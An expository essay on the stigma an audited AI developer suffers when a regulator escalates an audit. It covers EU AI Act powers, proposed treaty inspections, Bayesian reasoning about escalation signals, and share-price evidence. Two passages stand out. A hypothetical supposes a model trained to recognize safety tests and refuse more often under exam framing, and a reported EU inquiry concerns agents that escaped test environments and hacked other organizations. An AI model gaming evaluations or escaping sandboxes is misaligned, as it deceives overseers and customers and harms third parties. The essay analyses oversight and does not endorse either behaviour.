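# Signaling and stigma costs when an AI audit escalates

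## What it means for an AI audit to escalate, and who notices

In an AI audit, a body outside the developer checks whether a company or state follows the rules for its AI work. The audit may have two levels. The auditor first runs a fixed set of checks on every party, shallow enough to avoid exposing most trade secrets, and then looks deeper at any party whose results seem wrong. Outsiders who hear of the deeper look may take it as evidence of guilt, although nobody has found a violation yet. The deeper look is therefore a signal, and it can do considerable harm to an innocent party. Bank supervisors and arms inspectors have long faced this problem. It is newer in AI, where the European Union gained powers to inspect the most widely used models only in August 2026.

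In a hypothetical case, a regulator tests twelve large language models through the same interface that paying customers use. One test puts dangerous chemistry questions to each model twice, once formatted like an exam and once buried in ordinary office work, and counts the refusals. Eleven models refuse about equally often in both formats. The twelfth refuses 98% of the exam questions and 71% of the buried ones. The developer may have trained the model to recognize the test, or may have changed a content filter between the two runs. The regulator cannot tell which by asking more questions through the interface, so it requests the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, to run the model without the filter.

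The regulator is the *authority*, the body that decides whether to escalate. In other cases, the authority may be an international inspectorate or an appointed auditor. The developer is the *audited party*, which could also be a state. The gap between 98% and 71% is the *trigger*, the result or report that prompts an escalation. A tip from an employee could also have been a trigger. The request for the weights is the *escalation*, the move from an audit's fixed checks to deeper access or a formal inquiry into one audited party. If the filter explains the gap and the developer has broken no rule, the escalation was a *false alarm*, even if the request looked sensible at the time.

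An *observer* is anyone outside the audit who may learn of the escalation and act on it. If a bank hears about the escalation and stops using the developer's model, the lost contract is part of the developer's *stigma cost*. This is the loss, apart from any penalty, that an audited party suffers because observers treat the escalation as a bad sign.

### The ladder in EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can enforce them against any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

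The Act gives the Commission a series of increasingly demanding steps. *Article 91* covers requests for information, *Article 92* covers evaluations of a model, and *Article 101* covers fines. The Commission added procedural details in July 2026 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*.

| Step | What the Commission can ask for | Fine attached to the step |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Documentation that the Act obliges the provider to draw up, and any other information necessary to assess compliance | For refusing, or for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
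| Structured dialogue (Articles 91 and 92) | Talks; before an evaluation, these can cover internal testing, safeguards and risk procedures | None in Article 101 |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model: programming interface, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure | For withholding access |
| Proceedings (Article 101) | A written reply to preliminary findings, if the provider wishes to give one, within at least 21 days | For the infringement itself |

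The ceiling for all these fines is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An evaluation can go much further than the invented regulator's request for weights. The European Commission can ask to inspect and modify the state of the system while the model is running, and it can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs of what the evaluators did, where this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. This protects the test from a provider who might otherwise learn what the evaluators look for, but it also leaves an innocent provider less able to tell worried customers what the evaluators examined.

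The steps are less strictly ordered than the table suggests. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue before a request for information, before a request for access, or not at all. It may open an evaluation because earlier answers were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk, the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. Investigating systemic risk does not require a failed request first. A common starting point would be a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel* reproduces the provision that lets the panel warn the AI Office of a concrete risk. Companies that build on a model can also prompt an evaluation by reporting a suspected infringement through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*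 (2026). An outsider who knows only that an evaluation is under way therefore cannot tell whether the provider gave insufficient answers, the panel issued an alert, or a downstream company complained.

Even a request for information, the lowest step, is ambiguous. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information", with added questions for providers of models with systemic risk. A questionnaire sent to every provider in a class is a fixed check, but the same legal instrument becomes an escalation when the authority sends it to one company because of something that company did. Press coverage may not make this distinction clear. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Euronews report of requests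 to OpenAI and Anthropic under a headline beginning "EU investigates".

EU law gives that headline some support. The regulation lists all four steps in the table, even an invitation to a dialogue, among actions taken for an investigation or proceedings. Each step restarts the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, normally up to a total of ten years.

The Commission can also act before it has proved an infringement. If it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask for measures to reduce the risk. Its powers under the European Commission's *Article 93* include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model.

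The regulation has one provision for false alarms. If the European Commission opens proceedings and then finds no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a formal decision, which it can later reopen. A provider whose documents or weights turn out to be in order before proceedings begin gets no such decision. The invented developer could hand over its weights, pass every test and still have no official document to show the bank. The regulation's confidentiality rules mainly protect business secrets in the file, rather than keeping the inquiry itself secret.

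### Ladders proposed for agreements between states

No treaty yet gives inspectors comparable powers over AI, but in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale computing, ranging from security features inside AI chips to interviews and whistleblower programs. In normal operation, the checks are meant to reveal as little as possible. Ideally, an automated test of a state's models and code would output only a yes or no.

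In an appendix on ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could relax that restraint by degrees. The verifier first asks for clarification. If the answer does not help, it opens a focused investigation, applying its ordinary methods more intensely to the suspicious area by sampling more data centers, chips, pieces of computing work or interviewees, and by assigning more analysts. The next step is to reveal more information. Tests give more than a yes or no, and more people may read the audited party's declarations, starting with the party's own most relevant employees and ending, if necessary, with the verifier reading the code directly. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that direct reading breaks the confidentiality that the rest of their design protects. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the party turn off some or all of its computing clusters during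 the inquiry.

They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous conduct, or penalties that apply only with some probability. These are meant to deter a state from building up a large violation through many small ones, each too unclear to punish. But they could also punish an innocent state that has a run of odd readings.

Baker and colleagues treat false alarms as a serious technical problem. They note that some anomalies have legitimate explanations, and they judge each method partly by how often it raises false alarms. They also argue that the burden of a focused investigation is useful because it gives the audited party a reason to make its declarations carefully. That argument is sound when sloppy records trigger the investigation, but weaker when the trigger is something the party could not have prevented, such as a mistaken tip. The appendix has no step for keeping an investigation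 secret from third parties. The closest measure elsewhere in the proposal, having all employees spend equal time with the verifier, is meant to keep a whistleblower from standing out and does not hide the investigation itself.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is more confrontational. It would ban large AI training runs under a coalition led by the United States and China. A state with a concern first notifies the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the concerned state can ask the treaty's Executive Council for a challenge inspection, which is a demand for access to a particular site. Scher and colleagues borrowed this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

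Such an inspection requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities and the consensus of the Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Once the Council agrees, the host state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected and the requesting state must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

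The draft's provisions on inspections and disputes do not address how to clear a state that inspectors wrongly suspected. The Council can decide that no further action is warranted, but it has no duty to say so publicly. Inspectors must protect sensitive information and report only what bears on the treaty, but these rules do not keep the inspection itself secret. At least the United States and China will always know of it, because the treaty's technical body must give them everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. A third state under suspicion is likely to fear these two observers most.

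### Four groups of observers

Some observers are entitled to learn of an escalation. In the EU, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which includes representatives of the member states, before it evaluates a model. Others read about the escalation in the press, hear about it from an employee, or see inspectors at the gate. How any of these observers can use the news depends on their relationship to the audited party.

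*Investors* can sell their shares, even if they don't think a violation is likely. A somewhat higher chance of a fine or recall is enough to lower the price they will pay for a share. If the company's shares aren't traded, the same doubt can make its next funding round smaller or more expensive.

*Customers* can cancel their contracts or postpone ones they were about to sign. A company that has built its own product on the model has particular reason to worry, because withdrawing the model could take down that product too. Such a customer may start moving to another supplier even if it believes the developer is probably innocent.

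*Rivals* can exploit news of an escalation. A competing developer can mention it to the suspected company's customers and try to hire its staff. A rival may even help trigger the escalation. The EU's complaints channel is open to companies that build on a model, and such a company can also compete with the model's maker. Between states, a rival that suspects cheating may abandon its own restraint. Baker and colleagues start from the problem that states may refuse to limit their AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same.

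*Other states* can retaliate against the audited party or the authority. A government that believes the suspicion may cut trade or impose sanctions. One that rejects it may defend its own company by pressuring the authority, a risk for any regulator of foreign developers. The most dangerous form of retaliation is in the draft treaty, which lets a state take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that another is developing superintelligence in breach of the rules. These actions include sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues make them a last resort, normally after measures such as sanctions, and have the Council review them. But "credible evidence" is close to the "credible information" that justifies an inspection, so a nervous government could treat the Council's approval of an inspection as a large part of the case for a strike.

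### Stigma cost, direct burden and penalties

A deep check is a burden even when no outsider hears of it. Engineers stop their work to set up access and answer questions. Evaluators see code and weights, which could leak to a competitor. The lost time and the risk of a leak are the *direct burden* of the check. A *penalty* is what the authority imposes for a violation, such as an EU fine or an order to give up AI hardware.

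One way to identify stigma cost is to ask which losses would disappear if the same escalation, with the same result, had happened in complete secrecy. The engineers would still have lost weeks of work, and any fine would still apply. The bank would not have cancelled, because it would never have heard of the request, so the loss from that cancellation is a stigma cost.

The test helps with less obvious cases. If the Commission keeps a model off the market while it investigates, the provider loses sales whether or not anyone infers that it is guilty, so the lost sales are part of the direct burden. Sanctions are a penalty if the draft treaty's Council calls for them after finding a violation, but a stigma cost if a single government imposes them because it has heard of an inspection, though the sanctioned state may see little difference.

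Falls in share price are harder to classify, because investors who sell on news of an escalation expect both a possible fine and lost business. If the company is guilty, part of the fall anticipates a real penalty, but an innocent company will not be fined for a violation, so the entire fall caused by the suspicion is a stigma cost for as long as it lasts.

A designer who confuses these costs may choose the wrong remedy. Narrower access to the weights would save the hypothetical developer some engineering time and somewhat reduce the risk of a leak, but it would not by itself bring back the bank.

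## Working out what an escalation tells an outsider

Whether the bank overreacted depends on how likely a violation was, given the request for the weights. An observer who knows nothing else about the suspected party should set this probability equal to the share of rule-breakers among all parties that face an escalation. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The probability the observer gives to a violation after learning of the escalation is its *updated belief*.

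The share depends on three numbers. The *base rate* is the share of audited parties in violation before anyone checks. The detection rate is the share of violators whose audits escalate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent parties whose audits do. Then:

updated belief = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose the base rate of violations is 2%, the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. These numbers, and all those derived from them below, are invented. Among 1,000 audited parties, 20 have broken a rule and 980 have not. The authority escalates against 18 of the 20 violators and, by mistake, against 49 of the 980 others. Of these 67 escalations, 18 are deserved, so an observer who learns that a party faces escalation can put the chance that it broke a rule at 18 ÷ 67, or 26.9%. This is about thirteen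 times the base rate, yet nearly three in four of the parties facing escalation are innocent. Only two of the other 933 parties are violators, so an observer who learns that a party faces no escalation can lower the chance to 0.2%.

| Base rate | False-alarm rate | Deserved escalations per 1,000 audits | False alarms per 1,000 audits | Updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 26.9% |
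| 1% | 5% | 9 | 49.5 | 15.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 90 | 45 | 66.7% |
| 2% | 1% | 18 | 9.8 | 64.7% |
| 2% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |

The detection rate matters much less. Even a perfect one would raise the updated belief only from 26.9% to 29.0%.

In the table, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% spares about 39 innocent parties from suspicion, but observers now think the ten or so who are still wrongly suspected are probably guilty.

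Nobody yet has a long enough record of AI audits to know the base rate. A rival that assumes 10% and a customer that assumes 1% can both reason correctly from the same escalation and reach estimates of 66.7% and 15.4%, respectively.

### Two ways to misread the news

Some observers hear that the checks catch 90% of violators and conclude that a suspected party is 90% likely to be a violator. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect. The 90% describes only the 20 violators and leaves out the 980 innocent parties, who account for most of the escalations.

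Other observers treat any official step as a finding, as if the updated belief were 100%. That can be much too high. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, usually start with a preliminary inquiry. Nearly half of these inquiries end without becoming a formal investigation, according to a 2011 inspector general's report cited in *Watching the Watchdogs* (Gerken, Irlbeck and colleagues, 2025). The share for an AI regulator could be higher or lower, depending on how readily it escalates.

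Some official steps are no evidence of a violation. If a regulator sends a questionnaire to every provider, innocent providers are as likely to receive it as violators, so the estimated probability of a violation stays at 2%. Outsiders can also easily count one suspicion twice. If an odd test result leads a regulator to ask for documents and then for weights, the request for weights is new evidence only if it depended on what the documents contained.

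### Why a modest doubt can cost a whole contract

An observer that updates its beliefs correctly may still harm the developer out of proportion to those beliefs. Suppose it would cost the bank €1 million to change suppliers now, and €5 million if the regulator withdrew the model while the bank still depended on it. If the regulator withdraws the model whenever it finds a violation, the bank should leave once its updated estimate of the chance of that finding passes 20%. The developer would therefore lose the whole contract if the estimate rose from 19% to 21%, and a further rise to 90% would do no more damage with this customer.

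With such a threshold, a worse test can harm reputations less. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, all 49 wrongly suspected developers would lose a customer like this bank. At 10%, 98 developers would be wrongly suspected, but the updated belief would be only 15.5%, so none would lose the customer. This is a poor reason to use a bad test. All 98 would still bear the direct burden of a deep check, and adding random deep checks can also dilute the signal without making the test worse.

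Thresholds are more dangerous when observers watch one another. Imagine a developer with ten lenders whose loans are all due, and enough cash to repay three. A lender that is 95% sure of the developer's innocence may still demand its money if it expects the other nine to do so. A lender that hasn't heard of the escalation may do the same if it sees others demanding their money. In a 1988 model by Chari and Jagannathan, some depositors know the state of a bank and others do not, and the uninformed may join a queue to withdraw because the people in it might have bad news about the bank.

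Morrison and White (2013), in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*, modeled how bad news about one bank can make depositors leave another, even when the banks do not lend to each other and their investments are unrelated. Depositors in the model choose between a bank and a safe investment. A sound bank is better than the safe investment and an unsound one is worse, but depositors cannot tell them apart and have no deposit insurance, so they rely on the regulator that licensed the bank. They also do not know whether that regulator is a good one, which licenses sound banks more than half the time, or a bad one, which does so no more than half the time.

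In Morrison and White's model, a regulator audits a bank and can close it if the audit produces hard evidence that it is unsound. A closure shows depositors that the regulator licensed a bad bank, so they think less of the regulator. Suppose depositors were 60% sure that the regulator was good. A good regulator's banks are sound 80% of the time, and a bad regulator's 50%. An audit exposes an unsound bank 60% of the time under a good regulator and 50% under a bad one. By Bayes' rule, one closure cuts depositors' confidence in the regulator from 60% to 42%, which lowers the chance they give the next bank of being sound from 68% to 63%. If they need 65% to prefer a bank to the safe investment, they all stay away from the next bank, although nothing about that bank has changed. Morrison and White conclude that depositors give up on banks too early because they ignore the benefits to bankers and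 borrowers.

Morrison and White use this model to explain a contrast in the British banking crisis. Northern Rock suffered a run in 2007 when the Bank of England publicly announced emergency funding for it, while HBOS and RBS received secret loans and had no such run. This is weak evidence because it covers only three banks, which may have differed in many ways besides secrecy.

AI customers who cannot inspect a model also depend on its auditor. If the auditor is found to have passed a dangerous model, they may doubt every other model it passed. They would probably leave more slowly than bank depositors, because rebuilding a product takes longer than withdrawing money. An escalation is also weaker evidence than a bank closure, which in this theoretical model rests on proof.

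### How silence can give a party away

A regulator that keeps its escalations secret can still reveal them by letting other parties show that they face none. Suppose that each of the 933 parties without an escalation may publish a letter from the regulator confirming this. Each has a reason to publish, since the letter lowers an observer's estimate of the chance that the party has committed a violation from 2% to 0.2%. Once all 933 have published, the only parties without a letter are the 67 that face an escalation. Observers then put the chance of a violation for each of them at 26.9%, as they would if the regulator had published a list of escalations.

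Economists call this process *unraveling*. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the argument for sellers who know more than buyers about their goods. When quality has several grades, the best sellers disclose theirs so that buyers can distinguish them from the rest. Buyers then expect less of the sellers who remain silent, so the best of those disclose too. This continues until only the worst sellers have nothing to gain by disclosing.

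US supervisors rate each bank from one to five after an examination, and the law forbids the bank to reveal its rating. *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008) defends this ban with a model that *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains. The model assumes that supervisors depend partly on what banks choose to tell them, and that a bank cannot fake its report. If results become public, a weak bank that is frank with its supervisor also suffers in the market, so it shares less when the supervisor most needs the information. Voluntary publication has the same effect as mandatory publication because of unraveling, in which strong banks publish and the market infers that silent banks are weak. The supervisor therefore has to stop strong banks from publishing so that weak banks will keep sharing information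 with it.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024) argues against such a ban because secrecy interferes with the pricing of risk and makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether examinations are timely and robust. For AI, the case for a ban is strongest where the authority needs voluntary cooperation, and weaker where it can demand a model's weights and run its own tests.

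Letters clearing a party after an inquiry can set off unraveling too. Suppose the regulator gradually clears the 49 wrongly suspected parties, and each publishes the news before the regulator has announced any violations. When 40 have published, the 27 parties still waiting include all 18 violators. An innocent party whose inquiry is slow now looks 67% likely to be guilty, although nobody has found anything new about it.

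One reason unraveling can fail is that proof may be expensive. Suppose companies' values are spread evenly between zero and €100 million, and proving its value costs a company €10 million. Companies worth less than €20 million then stay silent. Investors value a silent company at €10 million, the average for that group, which is also what a €20 million company would have left after paying for proof. But *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that a cost does not always prevent unraveling. If very bad outcomes are common enough, investors value silent companies so low that even moderately expensive proof is worth buying. The recall of a developer's main model could be such an outcome.

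A developer may also be unable to prove that it faces no escalation. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a common theme in earlier models, which is that unraveling fails if observers do not know how much evidence a party has and the party cannot prove that it has none. A developer can show a letter it has received from a regulator, but it cannot prove that it has received no others. More generally, *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unraveling breaks down when parties can verify their information only in part. An authority can therefore hinder unraveling by declining to certify that a party faces no escalation.

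Unraveling can fail to start when an observer acts only once belief crosses a threshold. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines observers who choose among only a few actions, which can leave a party room to withhold information. The bank can only stay or leave. If every developer keeps quiet, the bank's belief about each is 2%, far below its 20% threshold, so no developer gains anything from the bank by publishing a letter. Even if half of the 933 published, the belief about a silent developer would rise only to 3.6%. More than 97% of them would have to publish before a silent developer lost the contract. Investors are harder to reassure, because a share price can respond to any change in belief.

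Finally, observers may not be suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or hide it. That player earned more when the other guessed high, and the guesser earned more for guessing accurately. Even over 45 rounds, with players switching roles, many guessers guessed far above the true average of the hidden numbers, and players hid more numbers than the theory predicts. Guesses improved when the researchers told players how often others had revealed each number. Professional investors may be warier than these players, but a developer's ordinary customers might also fail to notice a missing letter until a journalist explains it.

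### Traces that reveal an escalation without an announcement

The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential, but its refusals to release documents can reveal them. In *Does FOIA Foil the SEC's Intent to Keep Investigations Confidential?*, Coleman, Merkley and colleagues studied refusals between 2006 and 2016 that cited ongoing enforcement proceedings. A company had a 9.0% chance of being under investigation in any given year, compared with 40.1% in a year with such a refusal. The SEC did not publish these refusals at the time, and 77% of them went to a single research firm, so only a few observers had this clue.

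Those percentages are chances of an investigation, which doesn't by itself mean there was a violation. In the base example, if a similar clue made an observer 40% sure that an AI audit had escalated, the observer's estimate of the chance of a violation would rise to only about 11%.

Outsiders can also detect physical visits. Gerken and colleagues used smartphone location data from 2019 and early 2020 to find phones that normally spent the working day at a company's headquarters but appeared inside an SEC office, or the reverse. Outside finance and utilities, the companies' shares did 3.93% worse than expected relative to the market over the three months after a contact. Shares also fell at companies under no formal investigation. News of the contact may have leaked, although a company's underlying problems could both attract the SEC and depress its shares. By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's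 *Insider Trading and Undisclosed SEC Probes* (2020) reports no market reaction around the date when an undisclosed investigation opens. The findings are compatible if news spreads slowly. In Gerken and colleagues' full sample, the fall was 0.09% after two weeks and 1.42% after three months.

An AI regulator can do some of its work through a programming interface and avoid visits, but outsiders could still see other signs of an escalation. The signs for AI described below are inferences from what a deep check might require, not reported cases.

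| Possible trace | Who might notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The developer delays a release | Customers, rivals | Bugs, or a shortage of chips |
| Inspectors arrive at an office or data center | Employees, neighbors, buyers of location data | A routine visit |
| The developer hires lawyers who specialize in investigations | Rivals, other law firms | An unrelated lawsuit |
| Managers tell staff to preserve their messages | Employees and people they talk to | An unrelated lawsuit |
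| Executives stop selling shares | Investors | A routine ban on trading before results |
| A data center suddenly uses less power | The electricity supplier, other states | Maintenance |
| The developer stops answering questions about inquiries | Customers, lenders | A new legal policy |

The entry on share sales has a parallel in securities enforcement. Gerken and colleagues found that insiders were 17.5% less likely to sell shares around a contact with the SEC. The drop in power use would be most likely if inspectors demanded a pause in computing. A pause could be easier to spot because, as Baker and colleagues note, large AI data centers often have their own electrical substations.

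Most of these traces are weak evidence on their own. Suppose half of the developers facing an escalation delay a release, and a fifth of other developers do so for ordinary reasons. An observer who sees only the delay should put the chance of a violation at 4.3%. Suppose also that 60% of developers facing an escalation hire new lawyers, against 5% of other developers, and that hiring and delays are otherwise unrelated. An observer who sees both should put the chance at 18.4%, just below the level at which the bank would leave.

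## Estimating the commercial harm to a suspected company

Most evidence on what suspicion costs a company comes from *event studies* of share prices, because outsiders rarely see customers cancel contracts. These studies measure the effect of news by comparing a share's return with the return expected without the news. There have been too few AI audits for such a study, so the best substitute is research on companies that the SEC investigated, some of which it never charged.

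### How an event study works

Suppose the developer in the opening example has listed its shares, and a newspaper reports that the regulator wants its weights. With hypothetical numbers, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Find the moment when investors learned the news. This is when the newspaper published its report, which may be weeks after the regulator sent its request.
2. Choose a window around that moment, often one to three days. A short window lets in less unrelated news, but a long one catches information that spreads slowly.
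3. Estimate the return expected without the news. The simplest estimate is the market's own return. A better one uses months of earlier prices to see how strongly the share follows the market. If the share usually moves 1.5% when the market moves 1%, and the market falls 1% that day, the expected return is −1.5%.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. If the share fell 6%, its *abnormal return* is −4.5%.
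5. Compare the result with the share's ordinary swings. If abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% on ordinary days, −4.5% is unlikely to be chance. If the standard deviation is 5%, nobody should read much into it.

Averaging over many companies reduces the noise. If 100 independent events each have a standard deviation of 5%, their average has a standard error of 0.5%.

The estimated harm can depend on the benchmark chosen in the third step. On 3 December 2026, US senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the suspected diversion of its AI chips, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The next day, Nvidia's shares were down 8.1% with an hour of trading left, while the S&P 500 index was down 1.5%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Two other chip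 companies, Broadcom and Advanced Micro Devices, were down 8.1% and 7.8% after bad news about OpenAI's revenue. Nvidia's abnormal return was −6.6% against the index, which an analyst might blame on the scrutiny, but close to zero against the two chip companies. Neither benchmark is clearly right, since Nvidia's troubles may have lowered the other two companies' shares as well.

Even with a good benchmark, an event study cannot separate news of an inquiry from news of the conduct behind it, because it measures the reaction to everything investors learned in the window. Investors learn from the newspaper report both that there is an inquiry and that the developer's model refused fewer dangerous questions when they were hidden in office work. Some would sell because of the test result even if no regulator had acted on it. Researchers can come closer to separating the two effects by comparing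 companies whose inquiries became public with similar companies whose inquiries did not, or by finding cases where the conduct was public long before the inquiry.

### Companies that the SEC investigated and never charged

An SEC investigation that ends without charges is the closest match to a false alarm. Solomon and Soltes (2021), in *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?*, used confidential records of all the SEC's financial fraud investigations in their period. Investors learn of an investigation only if managers disclose it or the SEC imposes a sanction, so the study could compare uncharged companies that disclosed an investigation with uncharged companies that did not. Over the following year, the companies that disclosed did 11.7% worse than those that did not.

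The sample covered 618 investigations at 587 companies between 2002 and 2005, and a quarter of the investigations led to enforcement, according to Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019). IR Impact's *IR papers* (2019) reported that, in an earlier draft of the study, the gap in returns between companies that disclosed an investigation and those that didn't was almost 7% after two months and 12.7% after a year. Shareholders were also more likely to sue companies that disclosed, and those companies' chief executives were 14% more likely to lose or leave the job. Companies that disclosed more prominently had worse returns. Solomon told IR Impact that "trying to get ahead of the story makes things worse".

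The evidence does not fully support that advice. The 11.7% measures the effect of publicity only if the two groups were otherwise alike, and they probably were not. Managers may disclose because a journalist already has the story or because the company has to correct its accounts, and either would hurt the share price anyway. A company with a serious problem also has more reason to announce it prominently. However, the 11.7% could understate the effect if managers who are sure of their innocence are more willing to disclose.

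Some of the uncharged companies may also have broken the rules, since the SEC can drop a case it cannot prove. Investors seem to have known something about the conduct. According to the abstract of a talk by Solomon, in University of Sydney's *Is “Not Guilty” the Same as “Innocent”?* (2019), markets had some ability to identify which investigations would end in sanctions. For an innocent AI developer, 11.7% is therefore better used as a high estimate than a typical one.

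### Investigations that stayed secret

Companies under investigation often do badly even when the investigation is not public. *Undisclosed SEC Investigations* (Blackburne, Kepler and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,948 investigations of 2,814 listed companies that the SEC closed between January 2000 and August 2017. Only 19% became public within ten trading days of opening, and 44% before they closed.

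On the day an investigation opened, the median company's return was 0.07% below the market's. The median gap grew to 2.09% after 100 trading days, 5.73% after 250 and 9.35% after 500. Leaks, underlying problems or the direct burden of the investigation could explain this slow decline.

The medians probably exaggerate the decline. A few very successful companies usually pull the market's return above that of a typical share, so a median company can fall behind the market without being investigated. Blackburne and colleagues also compared companies in the same industry and year, adjusting for factors such as size and debt, and found that annual returns were 3 percentage points lower for those under investigation. That figure includes investigations that became public, so it does not measure hidden trouble alone.

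The average investigation lasted slightly over three years, so many of the companies in Solomon and Soltes's study were probably still under investigation when the year of measurement ended. The 11.7% gap therefore cannot show how much of its loss a company recovers once the authority clears it.

Secrecy can also shift the loss from one shareholder to another. In the most severe cases, where a company later restated its accounts because of fraud or its shares collapsed, Blackburne and colleagues found that insiders were about 50% more likely than usual to sell in the ten trading days after an investigation opened. The extra selling came from executives rather than independent directors, and the buyers of their shares bore the later loss. Blackburne and colleagues recommend that a company either disclose an investigation or stop those who know of it from trading. A listed AI developer facing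 a secret escalation would need the same rule.

### Fines, reputation and who was wronged

When the authorities do prove misconduct, fines are a small part of the damage. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 companies that the SEC targeted for financial misrepresentation between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational penalty was over 7.5 times as large. They define this penalty as the expected loss in the present value of future cash flows from lower sales and higher contracting and financing costs.

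The reputational penalty can be estimated by subtracting other losses from the total fall in market value. For example, a company might lose €100 million in market value when its fraud comes to light. If honest accounts would have made it worth €25 million less from the start, and investors expect €10 million in legal penalties, the other €65 million counts as lost reputation. Any error in the €25 million or €10 million estimate makes the reputation estimate wrong too, as does any unrelated bad news.

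These companies faced enforcement actions, so most of their lost reputation was presumably deserved. The figure still matters for a false alarm, because it shows how large a loss investors fear from a proven violation. Suppose they think one would cut a developer's value by 20%. If news of an escalation raises their estimate of the chance of a violation from 2% to 26.9%, as in the base example, the share price should fall by about 5% (the 24.9-point increase times 20%).

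Armour, Mayer and Polo studied UK financial regulators that announced a case only at the end, together with the sanction. Investors learned of the inquiry, the misconduct and the fine on the same day, so the researchers did not have to piece together reactions to years of partial news. But the design cannot measure the harm from a false alarm, because companies the regulators quietly cleared are not in the data.

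Armour, Mayer and Polo found reputational losses where misconduct had harmed customers or investors, but not where it had harmed third parties. Research on pollution is consistent with this. Mirova, an asset manager, summarizes a study of environmental violations in which companies lost an average of 0.62% of their share value. Expected fines and clean-up costs accounted for most of the loss, and the reputational part was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same researchers had earlier estimated that lost reputation made up over 90% of the total penalty in fraud cases. Customers may expect a company that cheated them to do it again, but a polluter's customers still get the product they paid for.

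AI violations can harm third parties or a developer's own customers. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU's inquiries into the two companies concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations, which were third parties. The developer in the opening example may have trained its model to recognize a safety test. That would also deceive customers who relied on the result, so the fraud studies are a closer match.

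A developer that breaks a safety rule has not necessarily misstated its profits, so its investors would probably lose less than the fraud studies suggest. Customers would probably react more strongly than the pollution study suggests, because a regulator that finds a danger to third parties may withdraw the model from everyone.

The official name of an inquiry may matter less than the facts behind it. Some legal scholars argue that a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends criminal charges if a company meets certain conditions, carries less stigma than a conviction. Alexander and Arlen call this an unexamined assumption. If the assumption is wrong, calling a step a "dialogue" would do little to reduce the harm to a provider once the AI Office's underlying suspicion is public.

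### Anthropic's shares on 4 December 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. On Friday 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, although the Commission said it had only sent requests for information.

Anthropic's shares rose 4.1% that day, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, while the Nasdaq Composite index fell 2.4%. The simplest event study would therefore find an abnormal return of about +6.5%. Investors are unlikely to have welcomed the prospect of EU proceedings, and a likelier cause is a Wall Street Journal report the same day that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stalled at $50 billion. An analyst quoted by Kiplinger thought the stall probably reflected a shift in demand rather than a collapse, because Anthropic's revenue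 growth remained healthy. Investors may have concluded that Anthropic was winning OpenAI's customers.

The timing of the news also makes the harm harder to estimate. The news was out by about 1 p.m. in New York, three hours before trading closed, when 东方财富网's *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) carried it in China. The day's return therefore includes a morning when most investors had not heard of the proceedings. Comparing prices from just before and just after the report would be a much better test.

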